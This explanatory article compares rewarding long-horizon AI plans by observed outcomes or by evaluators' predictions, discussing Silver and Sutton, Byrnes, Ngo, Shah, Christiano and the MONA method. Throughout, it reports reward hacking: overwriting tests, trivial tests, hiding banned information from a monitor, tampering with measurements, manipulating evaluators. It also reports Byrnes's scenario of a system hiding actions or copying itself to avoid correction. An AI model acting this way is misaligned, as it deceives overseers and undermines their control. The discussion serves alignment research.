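# Rewarding Long-Horizon AI Plans by Observed Outcomes or by Predicted Consequences

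## What makes a long plan hard to reward

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by scoring its actions. The score is called a reward, and training makes actions that led to high rewards more likely. The method suits tasks with quick results, such as a game of chess, which ends within hours, or a piece of code, which passes or fails its tests in seconds. Here, a plan means a course of action that an AI system proposes or carries out and whose effects arrive over weeks, months or years. Examples include a new pricing scheme, a research programme and a change to a hospital's appointment system. Someone has to decide how much reward such a plan should get and when to give it.

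Developers can wait, observe a plan's results and compute an outcome reward from them. Or they can ask an evaluator (a person, an AI model, or the two working together) what the plan will probably do, and turn that prediction into a foresight reward, which researchers often call approval. The choice depends largely on whether outcome rewards teach AI systems to manipulate the measurements, and on how far ahead evaluators can predict accurately.

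### How a reward trains an AI system

Training changes the system's policy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), a survey of the field, defines a policy as a mapping from states to actions. In each situation, the policy sets how likely the system is to take each available action. For a language model, the situation is the text so far, and the action can be a word, a message or an entire plan. At every step the system acts, receives a reward and arrives in a new situation. An episode is one complete run, from instruction to final action.

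Training aims at a high return, meaning the sum of the rewards from a given step to the end of the episode. Later rewards usually enter the sum at a reduced weight. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on,

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) justifies giving immediate rewards priority on the grounds that uncertainty grows with delay. Another overview, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), interprets the discount factor γ as a survival probability, with a chance of 1 − γ that the interaction ends at the next step. If each step lasts a month and γ is 0.9, a reward twelve months away counts for 28 per cent of its undiscounted value. At 0.99 it counts for 89 per cent, and at 0 only the immediate reward counts. A developer who chooses a low γ therefore gives the twelve-month result very little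 weight, perhaps without noticing.

A value function estimates the expected return from a given situation, much as a chess player can judge a position to be winning long before checkmate. It is a kind of prediction, but training fits it to rewards the system has already collected. A value function for twelve-month results therefore can't be trained until some of those results have come in.

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which actions deserve credit for a result. Pignatelli, Ferret and van Hasselt (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that most decision problems give noisy, late feedback that carries little information about causes. Different sequences of actions may lead to the same situation, and many actions make no difference. If customers start leaving a company in December, the cause may be a decision from February,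 any of the several hundred decisions since, or a rival's price cut.

### One round of feedback a year

Reinforcement learning works in rounds. In each round, the system acts, receives rewards, and updates the policy it will use in the next. When a result takes twelve months, developers get one round a year. Trying a thousand plans in parallel gives each round more data and averages out some of the noise, but it does not add rounds. Fifty rounds, a modest number in this field, would take fifty years. Long before then, the developers would have replaced the model, and the market it first planned for would no longer exist.

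Ought, a research organisation that builds AI tools for reasoning, made the same complaint in a 2022 post by Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun. They wrote that gathering outcome data for multi-year forecasting, public policy and institutional planning is "somewhere between expensive and impossible". Data about what holds a viewer's attention, or what will happen in the next thirty minutes, is easier to gather. If developers train on whatever data is easiest to get, AI systems will improve fastest at tasks with short feedback loops.

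Long plans are hard to reward more because their outcomes take so long to observe than because learning from a single final reward requires too much data. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proved that, under standard assumptions about the coverage of the data, learning from one reward at the end of an episode is not fundamentally harder than learning from a reward at every step, as many researchers had assumed. It may need more data, but by a factor that grows polynomially rather than exponentially with the number of steps. This helps with maths problems, where a computer can check the final answer at once and run the next episode a moment later. It does little for a year-long plan, because the theorem concerns how much data a learner needs, and each episode still takes a year.

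An evaluator can predict a plan's consequences the same day, so fifty rounds take fifty days, or a few hours if the evaluator is an AI model. But the reward is only as good as the prediction. If evaluators overrate a certain kind of plan, training will produce more of that kind, and nobody will detect the error from the rewards themselves, because they don't depend on actual results.

### Two separate choices

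Developers choose whether to reward results or predictions, and they also choose how far back a later reward counts towards earlier actions. Discussions often treat these as one choice.

The optimization horizon is the number of steps over which rewards count when training optimizes an action. In ordinary reinforcement learning it covers the whole episode, so training optimizes each action for the current reward plus the expected discounted sum of all later rewards. In myopic optimization it covers a single step, so only the current reward counts. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, note that this is equivalent to setting the discount factor γ to 0. They also describe intermediate settings, where rewards within the next M steps count and later ones have no influence, whereas ordinary discounting reduces the influence of later rewards gradually.

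Suppose an AI system writes a friendly letter to a supplier in January, and the supplier offers a discount in June. With a long optimization horizon, the reward in June makes the system more likely to write such letters, even if nobody saw the point of the letter in January. With a horizon of one step, the only reward for the letter is the score an evaluator gave it in January, which may reflect what the evaluator expected to happen by June. In a post about the MONA paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah call the first route "foresight-via-optimization" and the second "foresight-via-reward". Both lead to a system that acts with the future in view, but foresight-via-reward requires a human to think of the reason for an action first.

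Crossing the two choices gives four combinations:

| | Later rewards count towards earlier actions | Each action earns only its own reward |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward from observed results** | A program learns a whole game of Go from who won | An advertising system picks one advert and earns a reward if the viewer clicks |
| **Reward from predictions or judgements** | Evaluators score every step, and training adds the scores up over the episode | People rate single chatbot replies, and each reply earns only its own rating |

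A familiar example of the bottom right-hand combination is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers have long used to tune chatbots. People typically rate individual replies, and *MONA three month later*, a follow-up post, describes this as myopic optimization of human approval. MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), a training method that combines one-step optimization with rewards based on foresight about long-term consequences, is another example.

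Developers can vary one choice while holding the other fixed. In their main experiments, Farquhar and colleagues gave two versions of a system the same feedback and changed only whether later rewards counted towards earlier actions. But the choices are not fully independent, and Rohin Shah called them "semi-orthogonal" in the discussion under the post. If a system proposes a complete plan as one action and receives a reward a year later based on the measured result, a one-step horizon does not restrain it, because that single reward already reflects the whole year's outcome. The MONA paper lists the extreme case among its ways to construct approval. An evaluator plays out the full episode in the real world and computes approval from the final reward, which recreates ordinary reinforcement learning.

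### "Process-based" and "outcome-based" supervision

Much of the literature instead uses the terms "outcome-based" and "process-based", whose meaning has drifted. Ought's post describes them as two ends of a spectrum of machine-learning systems. At the outcome-based end, developers optimize the whole system end to end on its final results. At the process-based end, they break the task into steps that people can understand and supervise those steps directly. Engineers' confidence in the James Webb Space Telescope was process-based, because it came from understanding the modules and the deployment plan rather than from watching many similar telescopes unfold in space.

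One of Ought's examples is an AI adviser on business decisions. The outcome-based version learns from the business returns on trades, product launches and hiring, so it favours actions that look good in hindsight. The process-based version imitates actions that look good in advance to a human supervisor, who uses AI tools to evaluate them thoroughly. A version in between starts from actions that people chose in advance and uses predicted long-term metrics to pick among those that look about equally good. Ought expected most real systems to end up somewhere in the middle.

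Ought's outcome-based end is the top left combination in the table, and its process-based end is roughly the bottom right. Moving from the first to the second changes both choices at once and adds the requirement that people can read and understand the steps. Process-based supervision can also be defined without that requirement. Steven Byrnes, in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, describes how long it took him to realize that Holden Karnofsky, who had cited Ought's post, meant something else by the phrase. As Byrnes came to understand it, Karnofsky's version requires that developers never pass a training signal through a stretch in which the system acts on the world and the consequences play out. An AI system could think for five hours, with no human able to follow any of it, and then propose to send an email. This would still count as process-based supervision as long as the system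 had no contact with the outside world during those hours.

Research on mathematical reasoning uses "outcome" and "process" in a narrower sense, to mean the final answer and the reasoning steps. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) found that the two kinds of feedback led to about the same rate of final-answer errors, and that outcome feedback needed less labelling. Getting the reasoning right as well required feedback on the steps, or a learned reward model that emulated it. The best results cut reasoning errors among solutions with correct answers from 14.0 to 3.4 per cent. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman and colleagues, 2023) used reward models to pick the best of 500 candidate solutions to each problem. Models trained with feedback on each step picked better than models trained on final answers at every amount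 of data tested, partly because checking only the final answer accepts solutions that reach the right answer by wrong reasoning.

"Process" in these papers means a score for each step. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), on training small language models for mathematics, still uses this sense when it contrasts dense feedback along the reasoning chain with a single reward for the outcome. The term doesn't specify the optimization horizon. Farquhar and colleagues warn that if developers score each step and then let ordinary reinforcement learning add up the scores, the system has an incentive to follow a process that looks good and also brings a high outcome reward. This is compatible with reward hacking, which means getting a high reward through behaviour the designer would reject if they understood it. Readers therefore can't judge much about a proposal's safety from the label "process-based"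 until they know which actions each score trains.

### Three plans for a subscription service

In an invented example, a company that sells a monthly subscription asks an AI system for plans to keep more of its customers. The system proposes three plans, each scored by the change in customers kept per 100 compared with doing nothing.

Plan A is a redesign of the service that looks good in mock-ups. Subscribers like the novelty for a few months, then begin to miss the features that were removed. Plan B sends customers a reminder before each bill. Evaluators expect only a small gain because they worry that reminders will prompt some people to cancel, but customers come to trust a company that warns them before charging them. Plan C hides the cancellation page behind several menus. Evaluators recognize its purpose and rate it much lower, but the company's dashboard counts customers who can't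 find the page as retained.

| Plan | Evaluators predict | Measured at 3 months | Measured at 12 months | True outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: redesign | +4 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| B: billing reminders | +1 | +2 | +3 | +3 |
| C: obscured cancellation page | −5 | +5 | +6 | −8 |

The measured outcome is what the instruments record, and the true outcome is what a careful investigation would find. The two are the same for A and B but differ by 14 points for C, because the investigation would also count the harm to people who keep paying for something they tried to cancel. That harm is converted here into the same units as the rest of the table.

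Plan B is the best of the three but comes second under both rewards. Plan C scores highest with an outcome reward at twelve months, so training with that reward makes plans like C more common, while plan A scores highest with a foresight reward.

Each plan here is a single proposal, so the optimization horizon does not affect the result. It would matter if the system carried out plan C itself in stages, for example by moving the cancellation link in spring and closing the telephone line in autumn. If neither change stopped many people from cancelling without the other, this would be multi-step reward hacking, in which an early action prepares for a later one. With a long optimization horizon, the autumn figures would reinforce the spring change too, whereas with a one-step horizon only the spring figures would.

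The size of the errors is a poor guide to the damage, because training favours the plan with the highest score even when that score is wrong. One large error in a plan's favour can therefore do more harm than several small ones. The twelve-month measurement is exactly right about two of the three plans, while the evaluators are wrong about all three, by 5, 2 and 3 points. Yet the company ends up at −8 with the outcome reward and at −1 with the foresight reward. Which reward does better also depends on the plans available. Without plan C, the outcome reward leads to plan B, the right answer, while the foresight reward still leads to the redesign.

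## The case for waiting for observed outcomes

In the subscription example, training on the evaluators' scores would have reinforced a different plan instead of the billing reminders, the best of the three. Supporters of outcome rewards expect such errors to matter more as AI systems improve, because a better system will come up with more good plans that its evaluators underrate.

### Silver and Sutton on "human prejudgement"

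David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading reinforcement learning researchers, make this argument about AI systems in general in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They use "human prejudgement" to describe what amounts to a foresight reward, where an expert judges an action before anyone has seen its consequences. They write that this usually puts "an impenetrable ceiling" on performance, because the system cannot discover strategies that the expert underrates. They suggest that an AI system trained on human answers from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and that one trained 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People got past each way of thinking by running experiments and looking at the results.

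Silver and Sutton want rewards to come from signals in the environment, which they call grounded rewards. A health assistant could earn reward from a user's resting heart rate and sleep, a language tutor from exam results, and a system that designs materials from measured strength. Human opinions can count too, if people give them after experiencing the result. For example, the reward for a cake recipe could come from someone who has eaten the cake and says it was tasty, rather than from an expert who predicts that from the recipe. They also want systems that learn over months or years, where a step that brings no benefit, or even does harm at first, may still contribute to a good result.

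Silver and Sutton acknowledge that a single measurement makes a poor goal for a general assistant, so they sketch a reward with two levels. A user says "improve my fitness", and a neural network turns this into a score by combining signals such as heart rate, sleep duration and steps taken. The assistant learns from that score without day-to-day human attention. The user occasionally says how satisfied they are, and this feedback changes how the network selects and weights the signals. If the user complains of exhaustion, for example, the network might give steps less weight. A small amount of human feedback could therefore direct a large amount of learning from measurements.

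They accept that real results take time. A new drug, for example, still needs trials that nobody can finish quickly. They count this delay as a possible safety benefit because it may slow AI systems' self-improvement.

### Move 37

The standard example of a strategy that experts underrate comes from AlphaGo's March 2016 match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players. On the 37th move of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals would hardly have considered playing. Commentators at first suspected a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game. Its developers had first trained it to imitate human players, then rewarded it for winning games against versions of itself. A panel of professionals who scored each move as it was played would probably have marked this one down, and training on their scores would have made such moves rarer.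 Silver and Sutton make the same point about AlphaZero, a successor that discovered new strategies in chess and Go and changed how people play both games.

Go is an unusually favourable case, though. The rules settle who has won, so the measured outcome is the true outcome, and a program can't get the reward for a win without winning. It can also easily play millions of games against itself. AlphaGo could try strange moves, most of which are bad, and lose without hurting anyone. A hospital that tried strange appointment systems at random would harm patients while it learned which ones worked.

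Silver and Sutton concede that the systems of that period did not move from closed problems with "precisely defined rewards" to open-ended ones whose rewards seem ill-defined. Move 37 is good evidence that training on results can find an excellent strategy that experts underrate, but it is weak evidence about retention figures or health data, where a plan can score high without producing a good result.

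### Why predict what you could observe?

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2020 that foresight rewards require the same judgment as outcome rewards but add prediction as a source of error. To judge well whether to approve an action by a system that finds novel strategies, an evaluator must imagine what the action will lead to and then decide how good that would be, which amounts to calculating an outcome reward in their head. Ngo concluded that the evaluator could skip the prediction and look at what happens.

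Ngo's example is an AI system that sends an email. With a foresight reward, the evaluator has to decide immediately whether the email was a good one. With an outcome reward, the evaluator can give it zero at first and reward the system later, after seeing from the reply how it went. Ngo thought this suited people better, because they find it easier to recognize a good result than to put a value on each step towards it.

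He also doubted that approval was inherently safer. If evaluators approve whatever they expect to bring in the most berries, the system learns the same strategies as it would from a reward for each berry, including acquiring power and resources where that helps. On this view, approval is safe only if it reflects something besides predicted results, and then it may fail to specify the behaviour that people wanted. Rohin Shah disputed this, arguing in part that evaluators with AI help could be more capable than the system they judge.

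Ngo's argument works best when results come soon and the measurements are reliable. An observed result includes only what somebody measured. The evaluators' low score for the obscured cancellation page reflected information that was missing from the company's dashboard. Ngo accepted that a system has more opportunity to manipulate evaluators if they wait to see more of an episode before judging it.

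Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, has compared the choice to a manager assessing an engineer's code. The manager can read the code and ask for the reasons behind each decision, or run it, measure how much memory and computing time it uses, and see what users say in the first hour. Christiano observed that running the code helps a great deal, especially when the engineer is very good, because the manager is then less able to judge the engineer's decisions on paper. He expected this to push companies towards outcome rewards even where they would prefer to avoid them. He considered this dangerous because the same rewards favour hiding faults in the code, and he worried that attempts to correct this would lead AI systems to scheme over longer horizons.

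### How one result trains many decisions

Suppose an AI system makes 50 decisions while running the subscription service for a year, and its only reward is the number of customers it keeps. The simplest training method works as follows.

1. The system plays out the year, and the developers record every situation and the action it took.
2. At the end they compute the reward R and subtract a baseline b, which is the average reward for comparable years.
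3. For every action in the record, training raises the probability of that action in that situation if R − b is positive and lowers it if R − b is negative, by an amount proportional to the difference.
4. The system runs again with the new probabilities.

After one good year, the method reinforces all 50 decisions, including the foolish ones. It works only because useful decisions occur more often in good years than in bad ones. Over many episodes, the method therefore reinforces useful decisions more often than it discourages them, while its effects on irrelevant decisions roughly cancel out.

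The number of episodes depends on how large a decision's effect is compared with everything else that moves the result. Say that one option for a certain decision keeps one more customer per 100 than the other, and that chance moves the effect of each decision up and down with a standard deviation σ of one customer per 100. A standard formula gives the number of episodes needed for each option to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference δ at the usual 5 per cent significance level:

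n ≈ 15.7 × σ²/δ²

If we could measure the effect of that one decision alone, σ and δ would both be 1, and 16 episodes per option would be enough. But the year-end figure contains the random variation of all 50 decisions. If these variations are independent, their variances add, so σ² is 50 and n is about 785. The two options together need roughly 1,570 episodes instead of 32. A company that tested the system in 100 cities at once would need almost 16 years. The same episodes can also be used to evaluate the other 49 decisions, as long as the system varied those independently.

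Halving the effect quadruples the number of episodes needed. A longer delay also increases that number, because more outside events can affect the outcome and each adds to σ².

Developers can reduce the noise with a value function, a running estimate of expected return. If the estimate of customers kept rises from 70 to 73 per 100 after the reminders go out, the reminders get credit for those 3 customers, whatever happens in the autumn. Jia and colleagues proved that scoring each step by how much better the action is than what the policy would normally do at that point leads to the same best policy as scoring the final outcome. Scoring each step by expected return without that comparison can lead to a worse policy. Developers often get these estimates by restarting from the middle of an episode many times and averaging the final results. This is possible when a computer can restart the task,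 as with a half-finished proof, but not when the task is running a company for a year.

### When a single final score is enough

Jia and colleagues' main result is that learning from one final reward needs at most polynomially more data than learning from step rewards. This result depends on recovering the step rewards from the totals. The learner searches for a rule that scores each step so that the scores add up as closely as possible to the recorded totals. It then uses this rule to fill in the missing step rewards and applies any ordinary method for learning from step rewards.

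Errors could cancel. The rule might overrate a decision in March by 5 and underrate one in September by 5, and the total would still match. The proof relies on many different histories leading into the same situation in June and many different endings leading out of it. If the errors before June varied much between episodes, the errors after June could not cancel all of them, and the totals would not match.

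The theorem assumes that the data cover what the new policy will do. Coverage is measured by the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes some action in some situation and how often the policy that gathered the data did so. Jia and colleagues showed that covering the individual steps is enough. Researchers had feared that outcome rewards would require covering entire episodes, which would take far more data. If a system makes 50 two-way choices by tossing a coin, each option comes up half the time, but any particular sequence of 50 comes up about once in a quadrillion episodes.

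This assumption is hard to reconcile with the argument from move 37. If no episode in the data contains anything like the new strategy, the ratio is infinite and the theorem guarantees nothing. The system has to try unfamiliar actions. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies systems that gather their own data in this way. Its method, which sees only final rewards, needs at most about H times as many episodes as a comparable method that sees the reward at every step, where H is the number of steps. But the theory counts only episodes and doesn't account for the harm a failed one does to the people affected.

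Researchers now know fairly precisely how much more pre-collected data is needed when each episode gets a single final score instead of a reward at each step. In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) found that learning a policy within ε of the best requires on the order of H⁴/ε² episodes, where H is the number of steps, against a known bound of H³/ε² with step rewards. The extra factor of H remains even when actions have fully predictable effects and only two are available at each step, so it comes entirely from combining H rewards into one number. In the worked example, which has 50 steps, it is a factor of 50. Ren and Xie also showed that learning can proceed at nearly the same rate when an evaluator only says which of two episodes went better.

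All this holds when the total is the sum of the steps' contributions. Ren and Xie proved that it fails when an episode succeeds only if every step succeeds. Such a task is like a combination lock with two positions on each dial, where someone who sets 19 of 20 dials correctly learns no more than someone who sets none correctly. In the worst case, the number of episodes needed grows like 2^H, where H is the number of steps, and for 20 steps their bound is about 260,000. With feedback on each dial, a handful of attempts would open the lock.

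Learning from only the final reward can be hard even when a task is short. Chen and colleagues constructed a two-step problem in which the reward depends on d features of the action. Existing methods need about d²/ε² episodes when each step is rewarded, but with only the final reward, the number of episodes every method needs grows exponentially with d.

Each sensible decision a company makes can retain a few more customers, but getting a drug approved or winning a lawsuit is closer to a task in which every step must be right. Such tasks are less of a problem for a system that is already competent. A system that gets each of 20 steps right half the time succeeds about once in a million attempts, but one that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time succeeds in 36 per cent of them, which gives its developers plenty of successes and failures to compare. Outcome training is therefore better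 suited to improving a capable system than to teaching a long task from nothing.

Theory also doesn't settle which method works better in practice. *Let's Verify Step by Step* found an advantage for step-level feedback in mathematics, which *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates at about 8 per cent. Jia and colleagues suspect that such gaps reflect the limits of current algorithms rather than a lack of information in the final answers.

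### Training on results that arrive quickly

Developers already train AI systems on outcomes that a computer can check. Silver and Sutton give the example of AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that proves mathematical theorems. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning with a formal proof system, which checks each proof mechanically. Silver and Sutton also quote the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose researchers reported in 2025 that they gave their reasoning model "the right incentives" and let it develop its own methods, rather than teaching it how to solve each problem. For programming and the use of software tools, Silver and Sutton report that training increasingly relies on execution feedback, which comes from running the system's code.

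These outcomes arrive within seconds or minutes. A test suite can show that a program works today, but not whether other engineers will be able to maintain it in two years. An AI model can grade a long report against a rubric, a written list of what good work contains, but the grade reflects the model's judgement of the report and leaves out what happened to the people who acted on it. A user's thumbs-up is a real observation, but usually only of the first few minutes. Success with such signals supports the claim that outcome rewards build skill, but provides little evidence about rewarding year-long plans by their results.

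Even quick checks can fail, because a system rewarded for passing tests can sometimes replace the tests with code that always reports success. Farquhar and colleagues studied this cheating in their work on MONA, and Steven Byrnes uses it to illustrate his objection to Silver and Sutton.

### Byrnes's objection

Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees that learning from experience will probably produce the most powerful AI systems, but denies that Silver and Sutton have a way to make such systems do what people want. He uses their own examples. A fitness assistant rewarded for steps recorded by a wearable tracker could strap the tracker to a paint shaker, and one rewarded for sleep could drug the user. A tutor with five years to raise a Spanish exam result could bribe or threaten the examiner, or steal money in case it proves useful later.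 In these cases the measured outcome improves while the true outcome gets worse, and Byrnes thinks a sufficiently capable system would find such strategies.

Silver and Sutton would answer that the user's feedback corrects the reward. Byrnes replies that this feedback is one more measurement, which the system can raise by pressuring or deceiving the user. The paper is brief, so he is hesitant in reading its two-level design as a small learning system that sets the weights on perhaps a hundred measured signals. He argues that a clever method of choosing weights doesn't help if every combination rewards dangerous behaviour in a powerful system. His argument depends on that premise, which he doesn't prove. He supports it with examples and a challenge to propose a reward that he can't find a way to exploit.

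In their paper, Silver and Sutton accept that systems which act alone for long periods leave people fewer chances to intervene, and that systems which think less like humans may be harder to interpret. But they argue that people could often correct a bad reward by trial and error. If a system set out to make as many paperclips as possible, signs of human concern could change its reward long before it had used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to the way people set goals for one another and revise them when somebody exploits them, but say there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". On a DeepMind podcast, Silver similarly described a system that would adapt once it detected people's distress. He added that he did not claim to have the answers and that the subject needed an enormous amount of research.

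Byrnes agrees that trial and error works today and expects it to keep working for a while. Developers train a system, see it misbehave, change the reward and train it again. He expects this to fail once a system can foresee its developers changing the reward and plan around them, for instance by hiding its actions or copying itself elsewhere. Developers can give an outcome reward only after the plan has run, which is too late if the plan has removed their ability to correct the system.

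The disagreement is therefore about whether people will notice a bad plan while they can still reverse it. A company that hides its cancellation page will hear from angry customers and can put the link back, so Silver and Sutton's answer is reasonable in that case. It gives much less protection against a system that can suppress the complaints. Byrnes writes that short-term rewards might reduce the danger but would also give up the long-term planning that made learning from experience attractive. He considers MONA too limiting for the same reason.

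## The case for rewarding predicted consequences

With a foresight reward, an evaluator can give a bad plan a low score before anyone carries it out. Supporters add that for plans lasting decades, there is no real alternative to predicting the results.

### Approval-directed agents

In 2014, Christiano proposed "approval-directed agents". He described an AI system, Arthur, that always takes the action its human overseer, Hugh, would rate highest. Hugh can give a high rating to an action whose benefits will take ten years to appear, as long as he can see why they will. Christiano acknowledged that Arthur would miss some good actions, because Hugh can't anticipate every result he would welcome.

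In later work on designing rewards, Christiano considered effects that take 40 years to appear. Developers can't train a system on a long series of 40-year episodes, so he saw no option but to base the reward on what evaluators expect. Evaluators would have to predict an action's consequences and judge how good they would be. He accepted that the evaluators' competence would then limit the system's.

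Forecasts of an action's long-term consequences are noisy. Suppose an evaluator rates the effect of a cup of coffee on Alice's life by estimating how happy she will be in a year if she drinks it and if she doesn't, then subtracting. The errors in the two estimates will be far larger than the coffee's effect. Christiano suggested asking the evaluator directly which of two actions is better, and by how much. Two AI systems could then propose rival actions, and each would receive a reward equal to the evaluator's preference for its own proposal. Once neither can improve its reward, neither will propose anything clearly worse than an alternative it could think of.

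Rohin Shah, who later worked on MONA, defended approval in reply to Ngo's 2020 argument that evaluators should look at results instead of predicting them. Shah pointed out that nobody can wait 100 years to reward a single action. If evaluators don't predict the long-term effects, the AI system has to, and people can't yet trust it to act on what they consider good. Ngo agreed that feedback on plans lasting years or decades must involve some prediction. Their disagreement therefore matters most for plans whose results arrive within weeks or months.

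Shah mainly argued that small errors in an outcome reward can encourage catastrophic behaviour, while small errors in approval probably won't. Money, influence and protection from being switched off help with almost any long-term goal, so a system trained over a long horizon on a slightly wrong goal still has reason to acquire them. A slightly wrong approval score, by contrast, makes one poor action somewhat more likely. Shah also cited a boat-racing game in which an AI system collected points by driving in circles instead of finishing the race. He argued that an evaluator who watched each action would not have approved. Alex Turner, another safety researcher, added that approval would produce a dangerous system only if many nearly independent judgements combined into a dangerous policy.

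Ngo doubted that the judgements would be independent. In his berry example, every score depends on how the evaluator forecasts berries, and a small flaw in that method can affect thousands of scores. He also argued that an evaluator who would notice a grab for power when giving approval could notice it just as well when giving an outcome reward. Shah replied that people are better at judging actions than at specifying rewards. Shah's claim is more convincing if evaluators make scattered slips of attention than if one mistaken belief affects everything they judge. Neither he nor Ngo had measurements showing which kind of error is more common.

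### The MONA objective

Farquhar and colleagues developed the idea into a training method that can be written in three steps. In each situation sᵢ, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action a with the highest value of

r(sᵢ, a) + E[γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + … + γᵀ⁻ⁱr_T]

This is the expected return, where T is the last step and E takes the average over the ways the episode might continue. Myopic optimization keeps only the first term and favours the action with the highest

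r(sᵢ, a)

A system trained this way gets no credit for useful preparation. MONA therefore adds an approval term:

rᴵ(sᵢ, a) + rᴬ(sᵢ, a)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward, which is often zero until the task is finished, and rᴬ is the evaluator's estimate of how much the action has improved future prospects. In practice, developers can combine the two in a single score.

Farquhar and colleagues proved two results about how good a system can become if it optimizes only one step at a time. Both assume perfect optimization. If the approval for an action equals the return that an expert could expect to earn by taking over right after it, MONA produces a policy at least as good as the expert's in every situation, because at each step the system can choose the expert's own action or a better one. Perfect imitation, by comparison, could only match the expert. If the approval instead assumes that the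 best possible policy takes over, MONA finds the best possible policy.

"Best" here means best according to the reward the developers wrote down. If that reward counts customers who can't find the cancellation page as retained, rewarding plans by a perfect forecast of it will encourage hiding the page. In that case MONA creates the same incentives as ordinary reinforcement learning. Its protection depends on approval that reflects what evaluators understand and endorse, and a more accurate forecast of a flawed measurement can weaken that protection.

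### What the system has an incentive to control

The central theorem uses a causal influence diagram, a graph with arrows from causes to effects. The diagram marks the system's decision and the rewards the decision is meant to increase. The system has an incentive to control a variable if a path of arrows leads from the decision through that variable to one of those rewards.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action affects the next state, which affects the one after it, and so on to the end of the episode. The rewards from all these states count towards the action, so the system has an incentive to control every later state and reward. With MONA, only the action's immediate reward and its approval count. The system has an incentive to control those two and the state that the action directly produces, but not any later state or reward.

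The proof takes a few lines because the result follows from how the diagram is drawn. It assumes that later states don't affect the approval. If an evaluator waits until June before approving an action taken in January, the diagram gains an arrow from June's state to the approval of January's action, and the system again has an incentive to control everything in between. Even without that arrow, the system has an incentive to control the approval itself, for example by persuading the evaluator that a poor action will turn out well.

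### Why setting up a later hack earns nothing

In one task from the MONA paper, an AI system reads a programming problem and writes tests for a solution, then writes a program and is rewarded if it passes those tests. The system is also rewarded for writing valid and correct tests, but not for covering the whole problem. If the task is to count certain items in a list, the system could test only an empty list, where the right answer is zero. A program that always returns zero would then pass.

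The following scores are invented, with no discounting.

| First action | Score for the tests | Score for the program | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Trivial tests | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning makes trivial tests more common because they lead to a total reward of 1.8, compared with 1.5 for thorough tests. MONA makes thorough tests more common because it trains the first action only on that action's own reward, which is 0.9 for thorough tests and 0.8 for trivial ones. The evaluator only has to rate trivial tests slightly lower than thorough ones, without knowing that they lead to a worthless program. The system might still occasionally write trivial tests and then get full marks for the program, but those marks train only the second action.

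In a 2025 podcast interview, Daniel Filan asked David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, what happens if both sets of tests get the same score. Lindner answered that training would favor neither, so the outcome would depend on the system's existing tendencies. He thought the AI model that scored the tests in the experiments probably slightly favored thorough ones, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. He thought a human evaluator probably would too. If an evaluator preferred trivial tests, perhaps because they are quicker to check, MONA would reinforce them, because it removes the extra reward from the second step but can't correct a mistaken judgement about the first.

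### What approval may use

Approval can come from human scores or comparisons, a model trained to predict them, a hand-written formula, or an AI model that checks each step against written principles. Farquhar and colleagues also allow tournaments, prediction markets and entire research projects. These methods can take far longer than the decision they assess, because developers can use them during training, before the system has to act in real time. The system may also explain its action before the evaluator scores it, although this gives the system another chance to mislead the evaluator.

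Farquhar and colleagues do not allow approval to use the observed result of the system's own action. They also exclude step scores that developers derive from final results. This rules out estimates made by restarting episodes from the middle, because those estimates include the benefit of any hack that the rest of the episode completes.

Evaluators can predict an action's consequences in several ways, some safer than others. The most cautious is to imagine finishing the task themselves and ask whether the action would help them, which rules out any plan they couldn't carry out. They can also estimate how useful the action would be if the AI system continued the task, without seeing what it does next. Farquhar and colleagues expected this to be the right choice in many cases, because people can often judge a plan that they could not have devised or executed. Finally, evaluators can delegate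 the forecast to a more capable predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market.

A prediction market can introduce the problem that MONA is meant to avoid. In another task from the paper, a system summarizes loan applications and must leave out the applicant's nationality, even though that information would help it make decisions that earn a high reward. If the system hides the nationality in the wording, a trader may notice and bet on a high reward. The evaluator sees only the high price and approves the summary without knowing why the price is high.

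Shah made one exception, for systems that operate a computer. He recommended showing the evaluator the screen that appears immediately after an action, to catch simple mistakes such as clicking "Menu" instead of "Book" on a restaurant's website. This fits the theorem, since a system trained with MONA already has an incentive to control the state its action directly produces.

### Evaluators with AI assistants

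If approval can't reward what evaluators fail to understand, a natural response is to help them understand more. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, Christiano describes a method called iterated amplification. A person first trains an AI system weaker than themselves. Once the system is useful, the person consults several copies of it while judging its next actions. The copies improve as the system does. Christiano hopes that the person and the copies together will always be more capable than the single system they are training. By the end of training, the copies may be doing nearly all the work.

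Recursive reward modelling also uses AI systems to help with evaluation. Developers train assistants on tasks that people can judge unaided, such as checking facts or summarizing documents. People then use these assistants to evaluate harder tasks, and systems trained on those tasks can help evaluate even harder ones. In debate, two AI systems argue before a judge, and each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Shah described the judge and each debater as jointly evaluating the other debater.

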